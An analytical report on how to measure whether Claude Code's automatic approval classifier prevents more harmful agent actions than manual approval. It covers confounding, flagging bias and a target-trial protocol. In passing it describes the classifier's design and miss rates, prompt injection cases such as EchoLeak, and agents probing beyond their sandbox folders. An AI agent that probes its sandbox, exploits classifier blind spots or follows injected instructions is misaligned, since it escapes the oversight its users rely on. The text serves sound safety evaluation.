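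A randomized trial of a related question can help correct an estimate from records. Habibdoust and Song (2025), in *TrialCalibre*, describe BenchExCal, a procedure in which researchers first emulate a completed trial and measure the gap between their result and the trial's. They then use the same data and methods for a question that has no trial, and allow for a similar gap. Suppose the first emulation gives a hazard ratio of 0.80 where the trial found 0.90, so the records make the drug look about 11% better than it is. If a second emulation for a different disease gives 0.70, dividing by 0.80/0.90 corrects it to 0.79. In practice, researchers would consider a range of possible gaps instead of a single number. The correction works only if the bias is similar in both settings, and doctors may have different reasons for prescribing the same drug for another disease.

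## Early 2026: what agent deployment records contain

To compare two agent safeguards fairly, researchers need logs with enough information about why each session had its safeguard and about any harm that followed. In February 2026, Anthropic described its logs in some detail when it published its study of how much autonomy people give agents.

The study drew on two sources, Anthropic's public API and Claude Code. The API has thousands of customers and lets other companies build agents on Anthropic's models. From it, the study took a random sample of 998,481 tool calls (single actions, such as running a command). Anthropic could not reliably link these calls into sessions, so it analyzed each one in isolation. In Claude Code, it could follow whole sessions, and some analyses covered 500,000 of them, almost all software work.

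For privacy reasons, the researchers could not read the underlying conversations. They had Claude label the data, checked the labels against internal data where possible, and left out any cluster of similar API calls that came from too few customers. Leaving out these clusters protects customers, but it could also hide a rare kind of accident, which researchers studying safeguards would most need to find.

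The 0.8% of API calls that appeared irreversible include many actions that the user wanted, so the figure isn't a rate of harm. Anthropic also couldn't tell whether an action was real. It believes many of the apparent attempts to steal data were tests of agents.

### Experience and the choice of safeguard

As users of Claude Code gained experience, they skipped manual approval in more of their sessions, rising from about 20% to over 40%. They also interrupted the agent more often. Users with around 10 sessions interrupted it in 5% of turns, compared with about 9% for more experienced users, where a turn is the stretch of work between a user's message and the agent's next stop. Anthropic's explanation is that experienced users watch the work and step in when something goes wrong, instead of checking each action in advance. They may also take on harder tasks, which need more correction.

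The sessions without manual approval had no classifier to replace it, because Anthropic didn't release automatic approval until March 2026. But automatic approval also spares users the approval prompts, so experienced users were probably quicker to adopt it too. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, it began as a preview for Team customers, and developers had to enable it themselves.

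A difference of this size can bias a comparison by itself. Suppose half of all sessions come from newcomers, who skip manual approval 20% of the time, and half from veterans, who skip it 40% of the time. Veterans then account for two-thirds of the sessions without manual approval and 43% of the sessions with it. If 1% of newcomers' sessions and 0.5% of veterans' sessions end in harm, with or without manual approval, the overall risk is 0.67% without it and 0.79% with it. Skipping approval therefore appears to reduce the risk by 15%, although it has no effect in this example.

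Indirect evidence suggests that users' skill affects how sessions end. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covered about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A model read each transcript and rated the user's expertise at the task. Sessions rated novice reached a verified success, such as passing tests, 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for sessions rated intermediate or higher. But the study measured success rather than avoidance of harm, and someone can know a subject well without having used the agent much.

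Adjusting for that expertise rating would be risky, because the model based it partly on whether the user tended to correct the agent or the other way around. A user who has to approve each action has more chances to correct the agent, so the rating may partly reflect the safeguard. The number of earlier sessions doesn't have this problem, because it is fixed before the session begins.

The link between experience and approval may reflect differences between users rather than changes in their habits. The February analysis included only people who had signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day or more. Such heavy users may have disliked prompts from the start. In either case, an analyst comparing safeguards needs to adjust for experience.

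The pattern may also have reversed in August 2026, when automatic approval became the default on several plans. New users on those plans then got it without choosing it, while people who had already set manual approval as their default could keep it. The mix of work also changed. Between October 2025 and April 2026, the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, while the share spent operating software, which includes deploying it, rose from 14% to 21%. An analyst would therefore need to compare sessions from the same period.

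### How automatic approval decides

Many actions never reach the classifier. Anthropic describes three tiers in its engineering post of March 2026. The first lets through tools that can't change anything, such as reading and searching files, along with actions that the user's own rules allow. The second lets through file edits inside the project folder, because the user can review them later through version control. The third sends everything else to the classifier, including running shell commands, making web requests, changing files elsewhere and launching other agents.

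The classifier works in two stages. A fast filter gives a yes-or-no answer and leans toward blocking. If it flags an action, the model considers the same information again, reasoning step by step. In a test on 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees, the filter alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, while the two stages together blocked 0.4%. However, in the company's small test set, adding the second stage raised the share of missed overreaching actions from 6.6% to 17%.

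The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. The agent's explanations therefore can't influence the classifier's decision, and hostile instructions on a web page don't reach it directly. But the classifier's inputs don't always show where a detail came from. If the agent cancels a job that the user never named, they don't show whether the agent looked up the job's name or made it up.

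When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the user has to decide whether to approve the action. By November 2026, according to Anthropic's documentation on permission modes, approving it switched automatic approval back on. Because manual approval is part of how automatic approval works, a session that falls back to it hasn't departed from its assigned safeguard.

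The safeguard has also changed over time. In March, Claude Code ended a run after repeated blocks if no user was there to ask. By November, it refused the action and let the agent continue. The default classifier model had also changed from Claude Sonnet 4.6 to Sonnet 5, and Anthropic had added new blocking rules. Customers can add their own rules as well. A protocol therefore has to specify the safeguard's version and settings, much as the aspirin trial's protocol specifies the dose.

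Block rates also need careful interpretation. Cursor, which makes another coding agent, reports that its classifier blocks around 4% of the actions it reviews, but the classifier reviews only a small share of all actions. At Gusto, a company that uses Claude Code, about 10% of sessions included at least one block. The two figures can't be compared because the first is a share of reviewed actions and the second is a share of sessions. Neither gives the share of all actions that were blocked.

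Manual approval is just as varied. Anthropic reported that users approve 97% of the prompts they see. In June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had created a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost any command. Claude Code ignores the broadest rules during automatic approval, so for users who have them, switching from manual to automatic approval can increase the number of commands that are checked.

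### Matching the fields to a causal analysis

Customers can export event records from Claude Code to their own systems. The fields below come mainly from Anthropic's monitoring documentation as of November 2026. Anthropic's internal logs may contain different fields. Cowork, another Anthropic agent product, also exports the approval setting and the classifier's verdicts.

| Record | Use in a causal analysis | Limits |
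|---|---|---|
| Account age | Measures experience, a likely confounder, before the session starts | The analyst may have to count earlier sessions, and some sessions have no Claude account attached |
| Model version | Another likely confounder, since newer models may make fewer mistakes | One session can use several models |
| Approval setting | Identifies the treatment | Older versions of Claude Code don't attach it to each decision |
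| Changes of setting | Show when a session departs from its strategy, for a per-protocol analysis | The log can include what triggered the change, such as a keystroke, but not the user's reason |
| Tool calls | Help to classify the task and to find harmful actions | Full commands are missing unless the customer turns on detailed logging |
| Denials | Show what the safeguard stopped | They happen after time zero, and some result from a failed check |
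| User messages | Show what the user asked for and authorized | Claude Code hides the text by default, and later messages may depend on the safeguard |

Analysts should not adjust for denials. A safeguard works partly by denying actions, so comparing only sessions with the same number of denials would remove some of the effect that analysts want to measure. Denials are also a poor measure of harm prevented, because the classifier blocks some harmless actions and the user might have refused a dangerous one anyway.

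The records help show what manual approval meant in practice. Each decision has a source field that distinguishes a user's answer to a prompt from an automatic decision based on settings. An analyst could use this field to count how many actions in a "manual" session a person had approved. The field doesn't identify which setting led to an automatic decision.

A protocol that counts harm per session has to define where a session starts and ends. Claude Code assigns a new session number when a user clears the conversation, even though the same program is still running. If the user closes a session and resumes it the next day, the number normally stays the same.

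Changes of setting are especially hard to analyze because users often make them at particular points in the work. When an agent asks to run a shell command, the prompt can let the user approve the command and switch to automatic approval at the same time. Users can also start in a planning mode, in which the agent normally can't edit the source code, and choose automatic approval when they accept the plan. If an analyst counted the planning period as time under automatic approval, automatic approval would look safer than it is, because many kinds of harm were impossible during planning. This is a milder form of the immortal time problem in the early transplant studies.

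### What the logs leave out

The largest gap in the records is how much was at stake in each action. A command that deletes a database table can look the same whether the table contains test data or a company's only customer list. Claude rated the risk of API calls from 1 to 10 for the February study, but it had to infer the risk from the surrounding text, and Anthropic treats the scores as useful only for comparing actions. The logs also don't reliably show whether a backup existed. If users keep manual approval for their most valuable systems, an analyst without this information will tend to overestimate the danger of manual approval.

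Some information about the stakes of an action may exist for only one of the groups. Before running a command that would discard unsaved changes to code, Claude Code checks whether there are any and passes the result to the classifier. Because the check is done for the classifier, sessions under manual approval may have no equivalent record. Using the result to adjust for risk would then mean measuring risk differently in the two groups.

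The logs also don't show how carefully a user reads, since considered and reflexive approvals produce the same entry. Claude Code has a feature, off by default, that can export the time spent waiting for an answer. An approval half a second after a long command appears can't reflect careful reading, but a two-minute wait could mean that the user had stepped away. Carefulness is a confounder if careful users are more likely both to choose manual approval and to write clear instructions.

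Finally, damage may become apparent only after the log ends. A stolen password might go unused for weeks, and a faulty change might not break anything until the next release. Anthropic acknowledged in its June study that it could not measure real-world outcomes, including whether anyone later used the code from a session.

Late discovery of harm could also bias the comparison between manual and automatic approval. A person approving each action is present when something goes wrong and may complain in the chat, where a model reading the transcript would find it. If the agent works alone for an hour under automatic approval, the same damage may not prompt any complaint in the transcript. Automatic approval would then look safer partly because fewer people were watching, much as doctors find less disease in patients they examine less often.

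### Consent, retention and access

Privacy rules limit which sessions anybody can study, and for how long. Anthropic's *Data usage* lists the retention periods that applied in May 2026. Anthropic keeps the sessions of users on consumer plans for five years if those users let it use their data to improve its models, and for 30 days if they don't. The standard period for business customers is 30 days, but some Enterprise customers have an arrangement under which Anthropic doesn't retain their data. Separate operational logs cover speed and reliability, among other things, but contain no code or file paths, and users can switch them off.

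The long-term records therefore come mainly from consumers who agreed to share their data. They probably contain less work on companies' live systems, where a mistake can do the most damage. If an investigator learns of a problem two months after a business session, Anthropic will usually no longer have the transcript. Anthropic also removes identifying details from the data it keeps for five years. If that breaks the link between one person's sessions, an analyst can't measure that person's experience by counting their earlier sessions.

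Consent can also bias the sample through sessions flagged for safety review. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, the company may analyze these sessions even if the user hasn't agreed to general use. A dataset that included them would contain the worst sessions of people who declined, but not their ordinary ones. Anthropic's August 2026 comparison of harm under the two approval settings avoided this bias by using only accounts that had opted in.

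Outside researchers have access to much less data. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, examined public databases of AI incidents, which rely on news reports and voluntary submissions. They found that the databases lack the agent's activity logs and details of its system and tools. Their example is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker extract confidential data by sending an email with hidden instructions. Public advisories described the attack, but outsiders could not tell whether the model had mistaken the instructions for the user's or had recognized them as malicious and followed them anyway.

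Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers keep complete logs for an initial period, and for longer when agents do riskier work such as making purchases. They also want a record of each tool's state before, during and after the agent uses it. If an agent deleted a table, this record would help to show what was lost. The obstacles include storage costs, confidentiality agreements and uncertainty about legal liability, and developers have little incentive to share findings that reflect badly on them.

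Better incident reports would not be enough to compare safeguards, because they cover only cases in which something went wrong. To calculate a risk, a researcher also needs to know how many sessions ran under each safeguard without incident, and what kind of work they involved. A large customer may be able to collect better data than outside researchers, because it can export its own logs, knows which of its systems are live and which have backups, and may learn of damage that appears months later. But it has far fewer sessions than Anthropic, and serious harm may be too rare among them to measure.

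## August 2026: Anthropic's comparison of automatic and manual approval

Anthropic has far more sessions to study than any of its customers do. On 7 August 2026, it used some of them to argue that automatic approval leads to fewer harmful actions than manual approval.

### What Anthropic compared

Anthropic took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged for review, all from accounts that allow the company to use their data. For another study of Claude Code that spring, Anthropic used only data from consumer users who had opted in. If the flagged sessions also came only from such users, they include little work on companies' live systems.

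A model graded each flagged session on two scales from 0 to 10. One measured the severity of any harm. Overwriting a scratch file scored 0, deleting rows from a production database scored 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scored 10. The other measured how explicitly the user had asked for the action, so that Anthropic could separate harm users had requested from other harm.

Among flagged sessions under manual approval, 6.3% contained a harmful action of severity 7 or above that the user hadn't explicitly asked for. Under automatic approval, 2.4% did. Writing $F=1$ for a flagged session, the published comparison is

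$$\frac{\Pr[Y=1\mid A=\text{manual},\,F=1]}{\Pr[Y=1\mid A=\text{auto},\,F=1]}=\frac{6.3\%}{2.4\%}\approx 2.6.$$

Anthropic says the gap held at every severity level it tested. It gives no session counts, flagging rates or confidence intervals, and it mentions no adjustment for differences between the groups.

### Who chose each setting

Automatic approval was still optional in May and June, so only sessions where someone had chosen to turn it on used it. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an Anthropic article about three customers, describes how some engineers decide. Chad Kunsman, a cloud engineer at Gusto, turns automatic approval off and checks each action by hand when a session touches production infrastructure. Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, uses it for all his coding but turns it off when the agent reviews other people's code for him. If many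 users do the same, the manual group contains more of the work where a mistake can do serious damage.

The severity threshold adds to this problem. A session confined to a hobby project can't delete rows from a production database under any safeguard, so a group with many such sessions will have few harms of severity 7. The gap at lower severity levels is some reassurance, but less than it seems if a count of harms of severity 3 or more includes all the harms of severity 7.

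Other differences between users could make automatic approval look worse than it is. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of 201 developers, found that those who gave agents more autonomy also approved more actions without close review when an agent asked. If such people were quicker to adopt automatic approval, those left in the manual group would tend to be more careful reviewers. Vorwerck also reports that Claude works nine times as long between interruptions as it did under the previous default. If this makes sessions longer, each one has more opportunities for harm.

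The survey also found that 65 developers working on safety-critical systems approved actions without close review more often than their peers did, for six of seven types of action. Dangerous work and careless approval may therefore occur in the same manual sessions. The published percentages don't separate harm due to careless approval, which is part of manual approval's effect, from harm due to more dangerous work, which is confounding.

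Self-selection also affects Anthropic's claim that, among Team and Enterprise adopters, users of automatic approval ship about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to code). The busiest developers benefit most from fewer prompts and would probably have submitted more changes anyway.

### How strong a confounder would have to be

VanderWeele and Ding (2017), in *Sensitivity Analysis in Observational Research*, introduced the E-value to measure how easily confounding could explain a result. Suppose an unmeasured confounder multiplies the risk of harm by at most $R_1$ and is at most $R_2$ times as common in one group as in the other. It can then inflate the risk ratio by no more than

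$$B=\frac{R_1R_2}{R_1+R_2-1}.$$

The E-value is the strength at which the confounder could account for the whole observed ratio, $RR$, if $R_1$ and $R_2$ are equal. Setting $E^2/(2E-1)=RR$ and solving for $E$ gives

$$E=RR+\sqrt{RR\,(RR-1)}.$$

For Anthropic's ratio, this is $2.625+\sqrt{2.625\times1.625}$, or about 4.7. A confounder that made serious harm 4.7 times as likely and was 4.7 times as common in the manual group could explain the whole gap. If one of these numbers were smaller, the other would have to be larger.

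An E-value of 4.7 would be fairly reassuring if Anthropic had already adjusted for the kind of work, the model version and the user's experience. Without any adjustment, differences in the kind of work alone might explain the result. In the earlier invented example of two equally effective safeguards, production sessions were ten times as risky as routine ones and five times as common under manual approval, which made manual approval look 2.9 times as dangerous. If production work really is ten times as risky, it would need to be only 3.2 times as common under manual approval before it could produce Anthropic's ratio.

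VanderWeele and Ding also recommend calculating an E-value for the end of the confidence interval closest to 1, but nobody can do that here without the session counts. *Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values* advises researchers to name plausible confounders and compare the E-value with the strength of factors they measured. Anthropic could, for instance, report how strongly account age is associated with harm in its logs.

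### How flagging alone could produce the gap

The E-value addresses only confounding. VanderWeele and Ding warn that selection bias and measurement error need separate consideration. In this invented example, a coin toss decides the safeguard for each session, so there is no confounding. The two safeguards are about equally effective, and the pipeline flags every harmful session.

| Invented data | All sessions | Flagged sessions | Harmful sessions | Harmful share of flagged | Harmful share of all |
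|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual approval | 100,000 | 1,500 | 95 | 6.3% | 0.095% |
| Automatic approval | 100,000 | 4,000 | 96 | 2.4% | 0.096% |

These numbers reproduce Anthropic's percentages exactly, and the E-value is still about 4.7. The gap arises only because the pipeline flags more harmless sessions under automatic approval.

Anthropic doesn't say what triggers a flag. If the classifier's denials count toward one, its false alarms would add harmless sessions to the automatic group but not to the manual group. The bias could also run the other way. If the pipeline had flagged 4,000 manual sessions and 1,500 automatic ones, the same percentages would mean 252 harmful manual sessions and 36 harmful automatic ones, so manual approval would be seven times as dangerous.

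Ralph Horwitz and Alvan Feinstein made a similar error in a 1978 study of estrogen and cancer of the womb lining, which *Bounding Bias Due to Selection* (Smith and VanderWeele, 2018) uses as an example. They suspected that doctors were finding more cancer in estrogen users because these women had more examinations. They therefore studied only women who had undergone a diagnostic procedure, and the odds ratio fell from 11.98 to 2.30. But estrogen could itself cause the symptoms that led to the procedure, so the restricted sample included extra estrogen users without cancer, which made estrogen look safer.

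Smith and VanderWeele also calculate how strong selection would have to be to explain a result. Suppose flagged sessions are riskier than unflagged ones under both safeguards. Flagging could then account for a ratio of 2.6 if flagged manual sessions are at least 2.6 times as likely to be harmful as unflagged manual sessions. Any useful safety pipeline would easily meet that condition, so the calculation can't rule out selection bias.

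### The figures that would settle it

Research on policing suggests which figures Anthropic would need to publish. New York's police records cover only people whom officers stopped. Among them, officers used force against black people 1.29 times as often as against white people. Zhao, Keele and colleagues (2020) point out in *A note on post-treatment selection in studying racial discrimination in policing* that this ratio ignores any discrimination in whom officers stop. When they corrected for it, the ratio rose to 13.6 using census data and higher using surveys, although they call these sources crude approximations of whom the police encounter.

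The same correction works for flagged sessions, provided that unflagged sessions contain no serious harm:

$$\frac{\Pr[Y=1\mid\text{manual}]}{\Pr[Y=1\mid\text{auto}]}=\frac{\Pr[Y=1\mid\text{manual},F=1]}{\Pr[Y=1\mid\text{auto},F=1]}\times\frac{\Pr[F=1\mid\text{manual}]}{\Pr[F=1\mid\text{auto}]}.$$

In the invented example, the right-hand side is 2.64 × 1.5%/4%, or 0.99, and the gap disappears. Zhao and colleagues show that the ratio of the two flagging rates can be calculated from two percentages, which give the split between manual and automatic sessions among flagged sessions and among all sessions. Anthropic therefore wouldn't have to reveal how many sessions it handles.

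The condition about unflagged sessions is more likely to hold in policing, because officers rarely use force on someone they haven't stopped, but a safety pipeline will miss some harm. Anthropic would therefore also need to grade a random sample of unflagged sessions. Suppose the pipeline flags 2,000 of 100,000 sessions under each safeguard. By Anthropic's percentages, 126 of the flagged sessions would be harmful under manual approval and 48 under automatic approval. To close the gap, the pipeline would have to miss 78 more harmful sessions under automatic approval than under manual approval, which is 0.08% of the unflagged automatic sessions. If the grader found no serious harm in a random 4,000 of those, the upper 95% confidence limit on the rate of missed harm would be about 3/4,000, or 0.075%, just low enough to rule this out.

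### Grading errors and changes of setting

Anthropic doesn't say whether the grading model could see which safeguard a session had, or whether people checked its grades. Grading errors could create a gap where none exists only if they were more common under one safeguard than the other.

The grader is most likely to make such errors when judging whether the user asked for an action, because the classifier makes much the same judgment when deciding what to block. In March, Anthropic examined dangerous actions that the classifier had allowed. In most of them, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. A grader built on a similar model might make the same mistake about the same actions, and so leave them out of the count of unrequested harm.

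Grader error would explain the whole gap only if the grader missed 62% of the harmful automatic sessions and none of the harmful manual ones, which seems unlikely. If it missed a quarter of the harmful automatic sessions and none of the manual ones, the true figure for automatic approval would be 3.2% and the ratio would fall from 2.6 to 2.0. The grader might also count a click on "yes" as an explicit request, which would cause it to miss harm in the manual group instead.

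Anthropic also doesn't explain how it classified sessions that ran under both settings.

Suppose 2,000 flagged sessions start under each setting and 80 in each group end in serious harm. In 200 of the automatic sessions, the user switches to manual approval when the work becomes risky, and 40 of these sessions end in serious harm. An analyst who counts the 200 as manual finds 120 harmful sessions out of 2,200 under manual approval (5.5%) and 40 out of 1,800 under automatic approval (2.2%). Manual approval looks about 2.5 times as dangerous, although the two original groups had the same risk (4%). The early transplant studies made a similar error.

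Even small biases can matter here because they multiply. If confounding, flagging and grading each inflated the ratio by 38%, a true ratio of 1 would appear as 2.6. *Multiple-bias sensitivity analysis using bounds* (2020) extends the E-value to cover confounding, selection and misclassification together.

### The study of 1,053 paid testers

Anthropic's controlled study avoids most of these problems. A research vendor recruited 1,053 professional testers to work in a coding environment built for the study. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command never ran, even if the tester approved it. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what.

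The testers refused 13.6% of the commands, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The full breakdown can be calculated from the published counts.

| Dangerous commands | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

A person and the classifier judged the same command, so neither users' choice of setting nor the flagging of sessions can explain the difference. The result is strong evidence that people approving prompts mid-task overlook most plainly dangerous commands, and that the classifier catches most of them.

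Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue is a natural explanation for the drop, but the testers who got through 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked fastest. Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized when the dangerous command appeared.

It is less clear how much harm either safeguard prevents in real work. The testers had no code of their own to lose, and a developer may review a command more carefully when it could affect her own customers' data. There is little research on how much more carefully. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) reports that no earlier study had examined how developers decide on individual requests from coding agents as they arise during development.

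Real prompts can also be much harder to judge. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, 31 of 290 reports involved prompts that didn't show what a command would do to the user's files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it lets any code in the script run. People would probably catch even fewer of these commands than the testers did.

The classifier also does worse on harder cases. It missed 17% of the 52 real actions in Anthropic's March test, compared with 11% in the tester study. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested it on 128 deliberately ambiguous tasks, in which the user's aim was clear but the exact target or level of risk was not. Summaries of their paper put the miss rate at 81%. A miss rate on such tasks doesn't describe ordinary use either, but it shows how much the result depends on which dangerous actions a test includes.

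The tester study also didn't measure false alarms, so a safeguard that blocked everything would have caught all 1,053 commands. Anthropic earlier found that the classifier blocked 0.4% of harmless actions, which suggests that it doesn't block everything, but that figure comes from a different test with an earlier version.

If the catch rates from the tester study applied to real work, and both groups faced the same dangerous commands, manual approval would let through about eight times as many of those commands as automatic approval (86.4% against 11.0%). The ratio among flagged sessions was 2.6. Automatic approval was safer in both comparisons, but they give little idea of how much safer it is in practice.

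### The company's wider case

Anthropic's best argument is that tests with different weaknesses support the same conclusion. The tester study has no confounding but artificial stakes, while the flagged sessions involve real work but don't control for confounding or selection. An error that explained one result would not explain the other. Users also reject 39% of Claude's proposed plans but only 3% of individual permission requests. Most individual requests are probably safe, but the difference is consistent with people approving them by reflex.

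Anthropic says that automatic approval matched or outperformed manual review on every measure, but it doesn't report any human reviewers in the two outside tests of attacks. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding work. Anthropic strengthened the classifier used for automatic approval in response to this test, and the classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Trajectory Labs tested prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in content that the agent reads. None of its 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models under automatic approval. But only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with permission checks switched off, so the models provided nearly all the protection.

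Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, accepted that automatic approval is better than constantly asking people to approve actions. He noted that 11% of the dangerous commands would still have got through, and he wanted more independent confirmation of the results on prompt injection.

There is a case for automatic approval even if it is no safer than manual approval. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks switched off, and Anthropic built automatic approval mainly for people who work that way. Anthropic published no figure for harm in flagged sessions without permission checks, so its comparison doesn't show how much these users would gain from automatic approval.

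## November 2026: agents followed as a cohort, and a target trial for their safeguards

Three months after Anthropic published its comparison, Jiang and Colditz (2026), two public health researchers at Washington University in St. Louis, applied epidemiological methods to agents. In *Do AI Agents need Preventive Care?*, they followed groups of agents from task to task, much as the Nurses' Health Study follows nurses from one questionnaire to the next. In their design, an agent corresponds to a person, its underlying model to the person's genes, and the number of tasks it has completed to the person's age.

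### Curiosity and probing in 200 agents

Their safety study enrolled 200 agents built on nine models from five developers. Each agent worked through the same 18 data-analysis tasks in a sandbox, an isolated environment that resembles an ordinary computer. Jiang and Colditz wanted to know whether agents that open files they don't need are more likely to overstep in other ways. They called it "curiosity" when an agent opened a file in the task folder that the task didn't require, and "probing" when it went beyond that folder, for example by searching the system or trying something the environment blocked. The agents knew which files they needed, but nobody told them to open or avoid the others.

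Agents were curious in 23% of the 3,600 tasks and probed in 18%. The odds of probing were 1.96 times as high (95% confidence interval 1.08 to 3.55) when an agent had been curious earlier in the same task as when it had not. This estimate adjusts for the model, the task and how many commands the agent had already run. The interval is wide because tasks done by the same agent are not independent and only 72 of the 200 agents ever probed.

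Each task was a separate period at risk, which began with the agent's first command and ended when the agent first probed or finished the task. An agent counted as exposed only from the moment it opened an unneeded file. If Jiang and Colditz had labeled whole tasks as curious or not, an agent that opened such a file at its 30th command would have contributed its 29 earlier commands to the curious group. Those commands would have been immortal time, because probing during any of them would have ended the period before the agent opened the file. Agents that had been curious only in earlier tasks formed a separate category, like former smokers in a study of smoking.

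If curiosity causes probing, preventing curiosity would avoid about a quarter of probing events (5% to 38%). But the same circumstances could cause both. An agent that gets stuck might look through the unneeded files first and the rest of the machine next, and hiding the files wouldn't help it get unstuck. A randomized experiment in a sandbox could easily settle the question by removing the unneeded files from half of the task folders.

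In a second cohort of 106 agents, when two agents with the same model did the same task, one got the right answer and the other a wrong one in 19% of pairs. This variation makes comparisons of safeguards less precise, but it biases them only if users can predict it and choose safeguards accordingly.

Jiang and Colditz studied agents' behavior, not safeguards, in a sandbox, and caution that deployed agents may behave differently. They suggest using similar methods to monitor agents in deployment, where users choose the safeguards and experiments can do real damage.

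### A protocol for automatic against manual approval

Some software companies already use target trials to study their products. *A Human-Augmenting Agentic Workflow for Observational Causal Inference* (2026) describes how Netflix estimates effects such as whether playing one of its games makes members more likely to keep subscribing. Netflix can't randomize who plays, so its analysts first describe the ideal experiment, then check whether their records allow a fair comparison.

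Nobody appears to have published a target trial emulation of an agent safeguard, so the following protocol for Claude Code is a constructed example.

| Component | Target trial (constructed example) | Emulation in deployment records |
|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | New sessions in which a person is present to answer prompts, on accounts at least 30 days old, where both settings are available | The same, checked at the user's first request |
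| Treatment strategies | Automatic approval with the default classifier and rules, or manual approval as the user ordinarily practices it, kept for the whole session | The same, identified from the logged setting and software version |
| Assignment | Random for each session, at the first request, and users know their setting | The setting in force at the first request, with adjustment for experience, kind of work, agent model, plan, calendar week and estimated stakes |
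| Follow-up | From the first request until the first serious harmful action, the end of the session or 24 hours | The same |
| Outcome | A serious harmful action that the user did not ask for, discovered within 30 days | A model screens every session, and people who don't know the setting check those it marks |
| Causal contrast | Intention-to-treat effect and per-protocol effect on the risk per session | Effect of starting a session under each setting, and per-protocol effect |
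| Analysis plan | Compare the risks, allowing for repeated sessions by the same user and, in the per-protocol analysis, for the reasons users switch | The same, plus weights for differences at the start |

The protocol assigns sessions rather than single actions because the agent usually tries something else when the classifier blocks an action, so one decision affects the actions that follow. There is also a case for assigning users, since someone accustomed to automatic approval may read prompts less carefully when they do appear, and one session would then affect the next. But a user's work and choice of setting both vary from day to day, and assigning sessions makes use of that variation.

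Measuring risk per session also has a drawback, because sessions may contain different amounts of work under manual and automatic approval. Under manual approval, a developer might split a job into three sessions, while an agent with automatic approval would finish it in one long session. To check for this, the analyst could also count harm over the following day's work on the same project.

One user can contribute hundreds of eligible sessions. The analyst could use one of them or all of them. A third option, adapted from a method that Hernán and colleagues describe, is to include every session under the less common setting and a random sample of those under the other. This option suits the study if grading sessions is expensive.

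Time zero is the first request because the setting is already in force by then and the agent has not yet done anything. In sessions that begin in planning mode, the user chooses between automatic and manual approval only when accepting the plan, so the analyst should study these sessions separately and start follow-up at that choice.

### Sessions that change setting

The analyst ignores changes of setting when estimating the intention-to-treat effect. To estimate the per-protocol effect, the analyst censors a session at its first change of setting and weights the remaining sessions, as in the aspirin example. Returning to prompts after repeated blocks doesn't count as a change.

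The protocol must also specify which setting to attribute an action to when the setting changes at the same moment. If a user approves a shell command and switches to automatic approval in the same answer, the protocol should attribute any harm from the command to manual approval, because a person approved it.

An invented example shows the problem with sorting sessions by what eventually happened. Suppose 10,000 sessions start under manual approval, and each lasts two hours unless harm ends it sooner. Half of the users intend to switch to automatic approval after an hour. The risk of harm is 1% per hour under either setting.

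In the first hour, 100 sessions end in harm, 50 of them in the half whose users planned to switch. The other 4,950 sessions in that half switch, and about 50 of them end in harm in the second hour. About 50 of the 4,950 sessions that remain under manual approval also end in harm in that hour.

| Invented data, equally safe settings | Automatic approval | Manual approval |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions, by whether they ever switched | 50 of 4,950 (1%) | 150 of 5,050 (3%) |
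| Hours, by the setting in force | 50 of 4,950 (1%) | 150 of 14,950 (1%) |

Labeling each whole session with one approval setting makes automatic approval look three times safer than manual approval. Sessions switched to automatic approval only after a first hour without harm, so the 50 sessions with harm in that hour all count against manual approval. Counting each hour under the setting in use at the time removes this error.

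Counting hours works here only because the risk is constant. Suppose instead that the risk is 2% in the first hour and 0.5% in the second, again under either setting. The automatic hours are all second hours, so their rate is 0.5%, while the manual hours include all the first hours and have a rate of 1.5%. The analyst therefore has to compare sessions that have been running for the same length of time, as Mantel and Byar did with heart patients. Even then, the comparison is biased if users switch to automatic when the delicate part of the work is over.

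### Stakes that the records omit

The stakes of the work are probably the most important confounder missing from the records. A model could estimate them from text about the work, which would let the analyst compare sessions with similar stakes.

That text has to come from before time zero. Suppose an agent deletes a table and the user writes that it held the company's live customer data. A model that reads the whole transcript will rate the session as high-stakes, but it might have rated the same session as routine if the agent had not deleted the table. The rating would partly measure the outcome. Users who are watching the agent are also more likely to write such a message, so the error would differ between the two settings.

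*Information Set Emulation* (Fujita and Hattori, 2026) proposes rules for this problem in medical records, where a discharge summary may appear to describe how frail a patient was before treatment but actually reflect how the treatment went. Under these rules, for each feature a model extracts, researchers record what time it refers to, when someone wrote it down and when it became available to the person choosing the treatment. A feature enters the main analysis only if there is evidence that it describes the patient before treatment, and ambiguous features go into separate analyses. Fujita and Hattori tested the approach only on synthetic data.

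For agent sessions, suitable sources include the project's standing instructions and the user's earlier sessions. Even the first request may be unsuitable, because the setting can influence what the user writes. For example, a user who is about to leave the agent unattended may write more careful instructions.

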